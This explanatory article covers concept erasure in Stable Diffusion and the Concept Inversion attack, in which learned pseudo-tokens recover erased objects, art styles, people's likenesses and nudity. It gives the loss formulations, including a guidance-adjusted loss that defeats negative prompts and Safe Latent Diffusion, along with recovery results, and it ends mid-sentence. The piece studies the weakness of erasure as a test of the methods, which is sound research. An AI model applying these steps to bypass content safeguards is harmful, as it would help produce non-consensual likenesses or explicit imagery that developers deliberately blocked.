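# Learned pseudo-tokens that bring back erased concepts in diffusion models

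## How an image model reads a prompt and what concept erasure changes

Concept erasure techniques stop a text-to-image model from producing a chosen concept, which may be an object (such as a church), a painter's style, a person's likeness or nudity. Developers either edit the model's weights or change how they sample images from it. The first methods appeared in 2022 and 2023 and target Stable Diffusion, an image model whose weights anyone can download. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) wrote that their method "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Later that year, in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) circumvented it and six other methods without changing any weights. They used pseudo-tokens, which are extra vocabulary entries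 that match no real word and whose vectors are learned from a few example pictures.

### From prompt to picture

A tokenizer splits a prompt such as "a photo of a church" into words and word pieces and replaces each with a number that points to a row in a table. Each row holds one vector, called the token embedding. The row for "church" is the same in every prompt. A pseudo-token is an extra row added to the table that doesn't correspond to any English word.

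The text encoder then processes these embeddings together. Stable Diffusion 1.4, the version that the early erasure papers mostly edited, uses the text encoder of CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The encoder again outputs one vector per position, but the vector at "church" now also contains information about "a photo of a". The full set of output vectors, written $c$, is all that the rest of the model receives from the prompt.

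On the image side, Stable Diffusion follows the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). An autoencoder compresses each image into a smaller grid of numbers, called a latent, and the diffusion process runs on latents. Sampling starts from a latent $z_T$ of Gaussian noise. At each of $T$ steps (commonly 50), the denoiser, a U-Net, predicts the noise in the current latent, and the sampler subtracts part of it. After the last step, the autoencoder's decoder turns the clean latent $z_0$ into pixels.

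The word "church" enters this process through the denoiser's cross-attention layers. Each layer computes

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,\qquad Q=W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K=W_K\,c,\quad V=W_V\,c.$$

Here $\varphi(z_t)$ is the denoiser's internal representation of the latent at step $t$, with one vector per image location; $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned matrices; and $d$ is the length of a key vector. Every image location has a query, and every prompt position has a key and a value. The layer compares each query with all the keys, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to add up the values. Where a steeple is forming, the query should match the key for "church", so the layer adds the value for "church" to that part of the picture. $W_K$ and $W_V$ are the only denoiser parameters that act on $c$ directly.

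Training fits the denoiser with a plain squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon\big\rVert^2.$$

The autoencoder's encoder computes the latent $z$ of each training picture, and the vectors $c$ come from the picture's caption. The step $t$ and the Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ are drawn at random each time. Mixing $\epsilon$ into $z$ at the strength set for step $t$ gives $z_t$. The denoiser, with weights $\theta$, predicts the noise as $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)$. The double bars denote the squared distance between the predicted and actual noise, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all the draws. Textual inversion, the technique for learning a pseudo-token, minimises this loss by adjusting only one token embedding while $\theta$ stays frozen.

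A model that samples with these predictions alone follows its prompts rather loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced as a way to trade diversity for sample quality. During training the caption sometimes drops out at random, so the same network also learns an unconditional prediction $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)$, in practice its prediction for an empty prompt. The sampler then uses

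$$\tilde\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)+\alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\right].$$

The bracketed term is the direction in which the prompt pushes the image, and the guidance scale $\alpha$ sets how strongly. At $\alpha=1$ the formula reduces to the ordinary conditional prediction. Larger values amplify the prompt's influence, and 7.5 is typical. Several erasure methods in effect modify this term.

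### Why developers erase after training

The more obvious alternative to concept erasure is to remove unwanted images from the training data. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) reports that Stable Diffusion's developers first trained on 2.32 billion captioned web images, including those that the dataset's creators had marked as potentially inappropriate. For version 2.0, they filtered out explicit images and trained again, which took 150,000 GPU-hours according to Gandikota and colleagues. On 4,703 test prompts, the number of images in which a detector found exposed body parts fell by roughly half, from 796 with version 1.4 to 417 with version 2.0. But users complained that picture quality had suffered. *VisualErase* (2026) still describes exhaustive filtering of web-scale data as difficult.

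Requests to remove a concept can arrive after a model is trained, and this matters at least as much as the imperfect filters. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023) argues that creators should be able to withdraw their work from a model at any time, and that nobody can retrain a large model from scratch for each request. Its edit takes about five minutes per concept. Filtering the finished pictures would take even less work, and the first Stable Diffusion shipped with such a filter, but anybody who has the code can switch it off. For a developer who publishes weights, editing the weights looks like the only protection that stays with the model.

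### What each method alters

Research on concept erasure has grown a great deal since 2023 and now covers newer image architectures and video. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) still sorts the methods into those that intervene during sampling, those that fine-tune the weights, and those that compute new weights in closed form. The seven methods that Pham and colleagues attacked include at least one of each kind.

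Two of the seven methods leave the model's weights unchanged. A negative prompt replaces the unconditional (empty-prompt) prediction in the guidance formula with the prediction for the unwanted concept, so guidance pushes away from that concept. Safe Latent Diffusion keeps the unconditional prediction and subtracts a safety term from the bracket. This term points towards the unwanted concept and acts only on the components of the latent that the prompt seems to be steering in that direction. Both methods work only if the person running the model keeps the modified sampler.

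Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method of Gandikota and colleagues, writes a similar push into the weights. It starts from a goal stated in probabilities:

$$P_\theta(x)\propto\frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}},$$

where $\theta^*$ are the original weights, $\theta$ the new ones, $c$ the concept to erase and $\eta$ the strength of the erasure. An image $x$ should become less probable the more confidently the original model would label it $c$. Taking the gradient of the logarithm and applying Bayes' rule turns this goal into a difference of noise predictions, and that difference gives the training target:

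$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)-\eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)\right].$$

*FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes the same objective as a loss, the squared distance between the left and right sides, averaged over steps and noisy latents. The right side is the guidance formula with $\alpha$ set to $-\eta$. At $\eta=1$, it is the original prediction for "church" reflected about the prediction for an empty prompt.

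This erasure method requires no training images. The model being edited generates a partly denoised latent from the concept's name. A frozen copy of the original model then predicts the noise in that latent twice, once with the name and once without. The two predictions give the target, and one gradient step moves the edited model towards it. Gandikota and colleagues repeat this process a thousand times.

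The effect of erasure also depends on which layers are tuned. ESD-x tunes only the cross-attention layers, and it removes Van Gogh's style mainly when the prompt contains his name. ESD-u tunes the other layers and also weakens his influence on other painters' styles. Because ESD-u's effect is less tied to the name in the prompt, "Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" recommends it for objects and nudity. Stronger erasure does more damage to unrelated concepts. When the target was nudity, raising the erasure strength $\eta$ from 1 to 10 increased the reduction in nudity detections from 83% to 92%, but the loss of classification accuracy on images of ordinary objects rose from 7% to 34%.

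The other fine-tuning methods differ mostly in what they put in the concept's place. Ablating Concepts, the method of Kumari and colleagues, trains the model to make the same prediction for the target as for a broader anchor concept, so that "Grumpy Cat" produces some other cat. Its training prompts are ordinary cat prompts with the target's name inserted. Heng and Soh's *Selective Amnesia* (2023) trains the model to produce surrogate images when given the concept's name, such as clowns in one test on a film star. A penalty limits changes to the weights that matter most for everything else, and the model also trains on images of the concepts it should keep. *Forget-Me-Not* (2023) pushes the attention that image locations give to the concept's token positions towards zero in every cross-attention layer.

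Unified Concept Editing (UCE) needs no training loop. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replace each of the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ with the matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-W^{\text{old}}c_*\rVert_2^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W^{\text{old}}c_j\rVert_2^2.$$

$E$ is the set of concepts to erase and $P$ is the set to preserve. The vectors $c_i$ and $c_j$ are the text encoder's outputs for their names, $c_*$ is the vector for a substitute such as "art", and $W^{\text{old}}$ is the matrix before the edit. Because the expression is quadratic in $W$, linear algebra gives the exact minimum in under a minute. The method worked when erasing 100 artists at once, but erasing 500 badly damaged the model's output, raising the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of image error, from about 14 to 72.

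When the prompt names the concept outright, most of these methods do what they promise. Pham and colleagues erased ten objects one at a time, prompted with "A photo of a" and the object's name, and recorded how often an image classifier still recognised it:

| Method | What it alters | Church (%) | Average of ten objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | nothing | 79.6 | 77.9 |
| Negative prompt | sampling | 25.4 | 28.6 |
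| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | sampling | 20.6 | 23.0 |
| ESD | weights, by fine-tuning | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Ablating Concepts | weights, by fine-tuning | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Selective Amnesia | weights, by fine-tuning | 56.2 | 10.6 |
| Forget-Me-Not | weights, by fine-tuning | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| UCE | weights, in closed form | 10.0 | 2.9 |

### The concept's name in training and testing

All of these numbers come from prompts that contain the concept's name, which the methods also trained on. In the ESD loss, $c$ is the encoding of the word "church". UCE solves for the encoding of the name, and if the name has several tokens, it aligns the last one. Neither objective includes the other vectors that might lead the denoiser to draw a church, so any effect on those must come from generalisation.

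The 2023 papers did a little testing with reworded prompts. Kumari and colleagues tried misspelled names and found that edits to the cross-attention layers still worked, whereas an edit to the text embedding alone did not. Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-x to erase phrases such as "Famous Tower in Paris" and then asked for the Eiffel Tower by name. The original model produced the tower in 79 of 100 images, and the erased models produced it in 38 on average, nearly half as often. They took this as a sign that ESD responds to meaning and does not overfit to specific words. The nudity benchmark is a harder test because many of its 4,703 prompts never mention nudity, but they are still ordinary prompts that people wrote without trying to defeat an edit.

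This pattern led Pham and colleagues to hypothesize that erasure may be a kind of input filtering, and they based their attack on that hypothesis. If they are right, an erased model has something in common with a token blacklist, which *Forget-Me-Not* had considered as a baseline and judged inadequate.

### How papers score erasure

Object erasure is usually measured with a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Gandikota and colleagues generated 500 images per class and counted how often the classifier ranked the erased class first. ESD-u lowered the average over ten classes from 78.2% to 12.6%, but lowered churches only from 73.8% to 54.2%, because the edited model tended to drop the crosses and keep the buildings. Pham and colleagues measured 0.8% for ESD on the same class. The prompts were nearly identical, so the difference probably comes from the training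 run or the choice of layers, and no single figure is a reliable measure of how well ESD erases churches. Classifiers also fail to recognise some objects. Even without erasure, this one recognised a cassette player in only 15.6% of the images meant to show one, which leaves little room for erasure to lower the score.

Nearly everyone detects nudity with NudeNet, which marks body parts in an image. One of its classes has a higher false-positive rate, so Gandikota and colleagues checked images by hand to correct for it. The detector's settings seem to matter even more. Gandikota and colleagues counted 796 positive images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the benchmark, while Pham and colleagues counted 382 with the same model, prompts and detector. The two groups most likely counted different classes or set different confidence thresholds. Rates from two papers are therefore comparable only if the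 unedited model scores the same in both.

CLIP similarity needs no special detector. CLIP maps an image and the concept's name into the same space and measures how close they are, and a lower score should mean better erasure. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, report it beside classifier accuracy for seven methods, and the two measures rank the methods differently. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to do badly on the concept, had the worst CLIP score of the seven, 24.3, yet the classifier found the concept in only 0.6% of its images. UCE had a better CLIP score, 22.4, but the classifier found the concept in 4.4% of its images. Gradient ascent also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. The classifier recognised them in 52.2% of its images, against 75.0% for UCE. A low score for the erased concept may partly reflect the model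 becoming worse at drawing in general.

Researchers have no agreed detector for artistic style, so they rely on human ratings. In the study by Gandikota and colleagues, 13 participants saw five real works by an artist and rated, from one to five, how confident they were that a sixth image was by the same artist. Images from ESD-x averaged 1.12, compared with 3.21 for the unedited model's imitations. Genuine works by the artist averaged only 3.85, and works by a different artist with a similar style averaged 3.16. Even a fully recovered style should therefore score no higher than about 3.85, and a rating just above 3 is not enough to distinguish a recovered style from a similar one.

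Papers that attack erased models reuse these detectors and report an attack success rate, the share of generated images in which a detector finds the erased concept. False positives, which make an erasure method look weaker, therefore make an attack look stronger.

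## How a pseudo-token is learned against an erased model

The attack uses textual inversion, a technique introduced by Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) in *An Image is Worth One Word*. It was originally meant to let a text-to-image model draw things that are hard to describe in words, such as one particular teapot or the style of a little-known illustrator. Retraining a large model for every new object is too expensive, and fine-tuning it on a few pictures tends to make it forget other things. Textual inversion instead adds a word to the model's vocabulary and leaves everything else unchanged.

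### Textual inversion

The user supplies three to five pictures of the object, preferably in different poses or against different backgrounds, and chooses a placeholder string, which Gal and colleagues write as $S_*$. The placeholder gets its own row in the embedding table, and this row, a vector $v$, is the only thing that training can change. The text encoder and the denoiser stay frozen. The search then looks for the vector with which the model best predicts the noise in noisy copies of the user's pictures:

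$$v_*=\arg\min_v\;\mathbb{E}_{z,y,\epsilon,t}\,\big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c(y,v),t)-\epsilon\big\rVert^2.$$

Here $y$ is a short neutral prompt, such as "A photo of $S_*$" or "A rendition of $S_*$", drawn at random from a list each time. $c(y,v)$ is the text encoder's output for that prompt, with $v$ as the embedding of $S_*$. The rest of the formula is the model's original training loss. To learn a style, the user supplies pictures that share it, and the prompts become "A painting in the style of $S_*$".

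The token embedding is a convenient place to search because it is the first point at which a prompt becomes continuous numbers, and gradient descent can't move gradually between discrete words. A vector inserted there also passes through the whole text encoder, so it combines with the rest of the sentence as a real word would. Once $S_*$ has been learned from photographs of a toy, a user can ask for "a photograph of $S_*$ on the beach".

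An earlier system called PALAVRA also learned pseudo-words, but it trained their vectors to distinguish one object from others, which is enough to find that object in a photo collection. When Gal and colleagues generated images from such vectors, the images usually showed the beach or the moon from the prompt but did not show the object accurately. A vector may only need to encode that a mug is black and white to distinguish it from another mug, but predicting the noise in a picture of the mug requires more detail. Textual inversion therefore uses the denoiser's own loss.

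### One update step

Suppose the pictures show churches. As in the model's original training, the program turns one of them into a latent and adds known noise to get $z_t$. It also picks a prompt, say "A photo of $S_*$", and looks up the embedding of each token, using the current $v$ for the placeholder $S_*$. The text encoder turns these embeddings into $c$, and the denoiser uses $c$ to predict the noise in $z_t$.

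The program knows which noise it added, so it can compute the error. Backpropagation then gives the direction in which a small change to $v$ would reduce that error fastest. By the chain rule, the gradient is

$$\nabla_v\mathcal{L}=2\left(\frac{\partial c}{\partial v}\right)^{\!\top}\left(\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta}{\partial c}\right)^{\!\top}\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon\big).$$

The factor on the right is the error in the predicted noise. The middle factor describes how the prediction responds to the text encoder's output, and in Stable Diffusion this influence runs entirely through the keys and values of the cross-attention layers. The left factor describes how the text encoder's output responds to $v$. The update is

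$$v\leftarrow v-\lambda\,\nabla_v\mathcal{L},$$

where $\lambda$ is the learning rate. Fine-tuning would also change $\theta$ at this point. Textual inversion uses the weights to compute the gradient and leaves them as they were.

Each update uses one small batch of pictures and one random draw of noise, so it takes many updates to average out the effects of particular backgrounds and noise patterns. Gal and colleagues ran 5,000 updates for each concept, which took about two hours on two GPUs. They started from the embedding of a rough one-word description, such as "cat" or "sculpture". Pang (2024) found in *Cross Initialization for Face Personalization of Text to Image Models* that the learned vector often ends up far from its starting point in both length and direction.

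The original experiments used a latent diffusion model with 1.4 billion parameters instead of Stable Diffusion, and a different text encoder, BERT. But the method needs only an embedding table and a differentiable path from that table to the loss, and Stable Diffusion has both.

### What a single vector can hold

Gal and colleagues tested their vectors for reconstruction and editability. To measure reconstruction, they generated 64 images from "A photo of $S_*$" and used CLIP to compare them with the user's pictures. To measure editability, they put the placeholder into prompts such as "A photo of $S_*$ on the moon" and measured how well the images matched the rest of the prompt. A single vector scored about as well on reconstruction as a random selection of the user's own pictures. Adding a second or third vector did not improve reconstruction much and made editing worse.

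There was a trade-off between the two measures. Vectors close to the embeddings of real words were easier to combine with other text, while vectors further away reproduced the pictures more closely. The learning rate largely determined how far from those embeddings a vector ended up. Human-written descriptions of the same objects, some up to 30 words long, did worse than the learned vector on both measures. A study with 1,200 responses from human raters gave similar results.

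CLIP is more sensitive to meaning than to exact shape, and Gal and colleagues acknowledge that their method often misses precise shapes and captures only the "semantic" essence of a thing. This is a drawback for someone who wants images of their own teapot, but it matters much less for recovering an erased concept such as a church, where any recognisable example is enough.

One of their experiments resembles the later attack on erased models. When a prompt contained the word "doctor", the unmodified model tended to draw people with a narrow range of appearances. They learned a new pseudo-token from a small, more diverse set of pictures and used it in place of the word, and the images became more varied. Users could already prompt for this concept with an ordinary word, and the pseudo-token gave them another way to do it.

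The learned vector is tiny compared with the model. Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder uses 768 numbers for each token and has a vocabulary of 49,408 tokens, according to its settings on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) lists the denoiser at 860 million parameters, or about 1.1 million for every number in the pseudo-token. At four bytes per number, the vector takes up about three kilobytes.

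This makes pseudo-tokens easy to share. *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes public websites where people publish them and others download them into their own copies of Stable Diffusion. It gives a typical file size of around 30 kilobytes, compared with more than five gigabytes for a model fine-tuned with DreamBooth, another personalisation method.

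Textual inversion is also attractive as a probe because a three-kilobyte embedding can store little about how churches look from different angles and in different light. Most of that information has to come from the frozen weights.

### The same search on an erased model

Pham and colleagues ran textual inversion on erased copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and called the result Concept Inversion. Later papers often label it CCE, and *TINA* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still uses it as a baseline for a newer attack. For the five methods that edit weights (ESD, UCE, Ablating Concepts, Selective Amnesia and Forget-Me-Not), the procedure is ordinary textual inversion, except that $\theta$ now stands for the erased model's weights.

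Suppose a developer has used ESD to erase churches. The edited denoiser now predicts noise poorly for church photographs when it receives the encoding of "church". Concept Inversion trains on such photographs with the prompt "A photo of $S_*$" instead of the word, and adjusts $v$ until the predictions improve. If the edit changed the model's behaviour only around the encoding of the name, other vectors should still lead to good predictions, and gradient descent may find one.

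The attacker has a full copy of the erased model and knows how it was erased, but may not change its weights. If the attacker could change them, the exercise would be pointless, because fine-tuning on enough pictures would bring the concept back anyway. Someone with this much access usually has an easier option, since a malicious user can download the unedited Stable Diffusion, as Wu and colleagues point out. Pham and colleagues concede that their attack has limited practicality. The attack is mainly useful as a test of what erasure does.

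Pham and colleagues collected 30 example pictures of each object, 25 of each person and six of each style from Google Images. For objects and styles, they ran 1,000 updates on one GPU, a fifth of the number Gal and colleagues had used. They also had to produce many of the erased models, since the developers of the erasure methods had released weights or training scripts for only some concepts. Three of the methods need substitute or reference images to train on. For the object experiments, Pham and colleagues used pictures of kangaroos for all three, so that a model asked for a parachute would learn to draw a kangaroo.

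### Negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion

Plain textual inversion failed against the two methods that act during sampling. Against these methods, the search runs on the original denoiser and finds a vector that does roughly what the word "church" does in the original model. The modified sampler then suppresses that effect. The textual inversion loss does not account for this suppression because it uses only the conditional prediction, without guidance.

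With a negative prompt, the problem is visible in the guidance formula. Let $c$ be the encoding of the unwanted concept and $c_*$ the encoding of a prompt with the pseudo-token. The sampler uses

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)+\alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_*,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\right].$$

If the pseudo-token matches the concept's name perfectly, the bracket is zero, and guidance has nothing to amplify. The remaining term, the plain prediction for "church", pulls only weakly towards a church without guidance. This is probably why plain inversion didn't work, though Pham and colleagues report only that it failed.

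Their solution was to put guidance into the loss. The target is no longer the noise that the program added to the picture. It is the prediction that an unrestricted sampler would make for the concept's name, and the search adjusts $v$ until the restricted sampler makes the same prediction for the pseudo-token:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)+\alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_*,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\right]\;\approx\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)+\alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\right].$$

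The loss is the squared distance between the two sides. Treating them as equal and solving for the pseudo-token's prediction gives

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_*,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)=\left(2-\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\right].$$

At the usual guidance scale of 7.5, the factor in front is about 1.87, so the pseudo-token has to move the prediction in the same direction as the word "church" but nearly twice as far. Typing the word itself gives a factor of one, which the negative prompt cancels. The pseudo-token is a free vector, so it can move the prediction further in that direction than any real word can, and enough of the shift remains after the subtraction to draw a church.

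The same idea applies to Safe Latent Diffusion, but the computation is harder. Its safety term varies with the prompt and the step, and includes a running average of its own earlier values. Computing the term at one step therefore requires working through the earlier steps, and storing them all for backpropagation takes a lot of memory. Pham and colleagues instead approximated the term from a subset of evenly spaced steps. More GPU memory allowed a better approximation and a stronger attack.

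Safe Latent Diffusion has four strength settings. Concept Inversion overcame the weak and medium settings, and the strong one in most cases. The maximum setting was harder to overcome than anything else tested, but it can also replace the whole content of an image with something unrelated to the prompt.

Success against these two methods is weaker evidence about erasure than success against an edited model, because neither method removes anything from the weights. The attack does show that a sampler built to steer away from a named concept can fail even while the steering is on.

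### How much came back

For objects, Pham and colleagues repeated their classifier test on the ten classes with the pseudo-token in place of the object's name, and generated 500 images for each class. Averaged over the seven methods, the rate rose from 9.89% to 57.94%. Three of the ten classes show how much the results varied:

| Method | Ten-object average, by name (%) | Ten-object average, with pseudo-token (%) | Parachute, with pseudo-token (%) | Church, with pseudo-token (%) | English springer, with pseudo-token (%) |
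|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 23.0 | 79.5 | 95.8 | 72.0 | 96.4 |
| Negative prompt | 28.6 | 76.2 | 77.2 | 78.4 | 90.4 |
| ESD | 0.2 | 60.1 | 94.2 | 87.4 | 48.2 |
| UCE | 2.9 | 59.4 | 94.2 | 82.2 | 69.6 |
| Ablating Concepts | 0.04 | 45.5 | 92.4 | 72.6 | 32.6 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9 | 44.6 | 93.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6 | 40.3 | 78.6 | 65.6 | 8.2 |

The unedited model, prompted by name, scored 77.9% on average, with 96.2% for parachutes, 79.6% for churches and 93.6% for English springers, a breed of spaniel. The attack therefore recovered essentially everything from the two sampling methods, as expected, since they leave the weights intact. For the five methods that edit weights, the attack raised the average from 3.5% to 50.0%. This increase is a better measure of how well it works on an edited model than the headline figure.

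The version of the paper published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024 gives higher averages. Its main text covers only ESD, UCE, negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion, for which Pham and colleagues report a rise from 13.68% to 68.8%. The results for Ablating Concepts, Selective Amnesia and Forget-Me-Not moved to the appendix. Erased objects came back least with these three methods.

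A low score does not always mean that the attack failed. On the ESD model, the pseudo-token for cassette players scored 6.2%, but the unedited model scored only 6.4% for the same class. A pseudo-token can also score higher than the unedited model. The one for churches scored 87.4% on the ESD model, more than the word "church" scored on the original. The vector came from 30 church photographs, so it may produce more typical churches than the word does. On the Selective Amnesia model, the pseudo-token for churches scored 65.6%, but the name alone still scored 56.2%, so the attack added only 9.4 points.

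For artistic styles, 50 people each gave 96 ratings on a scale of one to five, in the format used earlier by Gandikota and colleagues. The average over the seven methods rose from 1.31 with the artist's name to 3.7 with the pseudo-token, and images made with the pseudo-token scored higher than the unedited model's imitations. In the earlier study, genuine works scored 3.85 and works by similar artists scored 3.16. The pseudo-token's 3.7 is closer to the score for genuine works, but the two studies had different raters and partly different artists. Pham and colleagues included no works by similar artists, so some of the recovered styles could be only similar to the erased ones.

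The pseudo-tokens also brought back likenesses of people. For two film stars, a celebrity detector's average recognition rate across the seven erasure methods rose from 8.2% to 65.6%, compared with 90.9% for the unedited model. The preprint's text gives 67.13% instead of 65.6%, but that is the average for the four methods in the ICLR version's main text.

On the nudity benchmark, the average number of exposed body parts that NudeNet detected rose from 26.2 to 170.9, well above the unedited model's 99.75. That comparison favours the attack because the test added the pseudo-token to every benchmark prompt, including the many that never mention nudity.

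The recovered concepts also worked in new prompts. Pham and colleagues repeated the reconstruction and editability tests from the original textual inversion work and found that erased models with a pseudo-token did about as well as the original Stable Diffusion. The tokens worked in the original model too. Textual inversion did much worse in a separate test on concepts that were rare or missing in the training data, which suggests that the search does not usually create concepts the model has not learned.

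*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark, found the same weakness with different objects and a different detector. It used ten everyday classes, such as aeroplanes, and learned a separate embedding from each reference image. With plain text prompts, ESD reduced the share of images containing the erased object from 96.1% to 26.5%, and UCE reduced it to 18.5%. But the benchmark found that existing methods largely failed against learned embeddings.

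### Where the search failed

Pseudo-tokens brought back some erased concepts much more reliably than others, although Pham and colleagues write that all seven methods "can be fully circumvented". On the Forget-Me-Not models, none of 500 images was recognisable as a church, none as an English springer, and only one (0.2%) as a chain saw. The average for the other seven objects was about 64%. Selective Amnesia also resisted the attack on some objects, with rates of 2.0% for chain saws and 8.2% for English springers. On the nudity benchmark, its average count of detected body parts rose only from 2.5 to 5.

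Pham and colleagues suggest that the models that resisted were often damaged. When they prompted the resistant Forget-Me-Not models for unrelated things, the images were poor. They saw a similar loss on unrelated concepts with Selective Amnesia's nudity model. A model that can no longer draw most things will also fail to draw a church, and it would be of little use to a developer. On this view, a score of 0% reflects the damage to the model more than the erasure of the concept.

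The evidence for this is fairly thin. Pham and colleagues show sample images full of artefacts but do not measure how badly each resistant model was damaged. They may also have caused some of the damage. Forget-Me-Not came with training scripts only for people's likenesses, so for everything else they adjusted the training time and learning rate until the erasure looked effective. They trained the object models for 100 epochs in layers outside cross-attention, but the style models for only five steps in the cross-attention layers. The pseudo-tokens recovered those styles well, with an average rating of 3.66. After a gentler edit, churches might have been as easy to recover as the styles.

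Damage is also a poor explanation for some of the partial failures. On the UCE models, the pseudo-token scored only 18.6% for golf balls and 20.6% for tench, a kind of fish, compared with 96.2% and 79.6% on the unedited model. UCE preserved unrelated concepts fairly well in the comparison by Lu and colleagues. The search may have been inadequate, since it ran for a fixed 1,000 updates, and a longer run or a different starting vector might have done better. A low score shows only that this search did not find a working vector, and one may still exist.

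## Why a new token works when the weights have not changed

Pham and colleagues take their results as support for the hypothesis that concept erasure acts as an input filter, which blocks certain requests but leaves the system behind it as capable as before. An erased model does not actually check the prompt, but on their account the edit has much the same effect, because the denoiser now responds differently to vectors near the encoding of "church" and more or less as before to the rest of the embedding space. They write that the erased concepts persist in the model, "albeit remapped to new embeddings". Lu and colleagues call this kind of erasure avoidance, as opposed to destruction of the concept itself.

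Pham and colleagues do not explain why seven methods with such different algorithms all act as filters. A likely reason is that the methods share two goals, to change what the model does when it receives the concept's name and to leave other prompts alone. A change that affects only the name and inputs close to it achieves both.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a prompt reaches the denoiser as two numbers. Two numbers also describe the picture, the first for how strongly it shows a church and the second for how strongly it shows a field. In the original model, the map from prompt to picture is the identity, so the picture's numbers equal the prompt's. The word "church" is encoded as $c=(1,0)$ and produces a picture with a church and no field.

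A developer now edits the map so that "church" mostly gives fields:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Wc=\begin{pmatrix}0.2\\0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

Anyone who tests the model by typing the word gets a field with a trace of church in it. But an attacker who can choose any pair of numbers only needs one that the edited map sends to $(1,0)$, and $v=(5,-4)$ does this:

$$Wv=\begin{pmatrix}0.2\cdot5\\0.8\cdot5-4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

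The edit weakened the church to a fifth of its strength, and the 5 in the encoding $(5,-4)$ makes up for that. The 5 also produces four units of field, which the $-4$ cancels. A pseudo-token can have this encoding even though no word does.

If the developer uses 0.02 and 0.98 instead of 0.2 and 0.8, typing "church" gives only 2% of a church. A suitable $v$ still exists at $(50,-49)$, about eleven times as far from the origin as before. With 0 and 1, the picture's first number is zero whatever the prompt, so no suitable $v$ exists. An attacker can therefore undo partial suppression by using a $v$ further from the origin, but can't undo complete removal. Testing with only the concept's name will hardly distinguish these cases, because a detector is unlikely to notice 2% of a church.

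The matrices in this example come from UCE's formula. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write UCE's objective with an additional term, $\lambda\lVert W-W^{\text{old}}\rVert_F^2$, which penalises any change to the matrix. If the old matrix is the identity, the substitute is $(0,1)$ and the developer lists no concepts to preserve, the best new matrix and the vector that defeats it are

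$$W=\begin{pmatrix}\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}&0\\[2pt]\frac{1}{1+\lambda}&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad v=\left(1+\frac1\lambda,\;-\frac1\lambda\right).$$

Setting $\lambda=1/4$ gives the milder edit and $\lambda=1/49$ the stronger one. The church disappears completely only as $\lambda$ approaches zero, when the objective no longer penalizes changes to the rest of the matrix. Leaving the list of preserved concepts empty is realistic, since Gandikota and colleagues did the same when they used UCE to erase objects.

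Real prompts have far more than two dimensions, which gives the attacker another option. Suppose the prompt has a third number for "kirk", a Scots word for church, and the original model adds it to the picture's church number. A developer may reduce the effect of "church" to exactly zero and never think of "kirk". The input $(0,0,1)$ then still gives a perfect church, and the attacker doesn't have to go far out to find it. Truly removing the concept means that no input produces a church, which is a much stronger condition than removing the effect of the name.

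These two kinds of recovery should transfer differently to other models. The vector $(5,-4)$ fits one particular edit. Under the stronger edit it gives $(0.1,0.9)$, which is mostly field. The "kirk" vector works in the original model and in any erased model whose developer edited only "church".

### What the example leaves out

In Stable Diffusion, one vector has to get the right output from the key and value matrices of every cross-attention layer at once. For UCE this turns out to be no obstacle. In the solution that Gong and colleagues write out, every new matrix has the form $W_i^{\text{new}}=W_i^{\text{old}}M$. The factor $M$ depends only on the encodings of the concepts, so it is the same in every layer. If $M$ has an inverse, as it normally does when the suppression is partial, then

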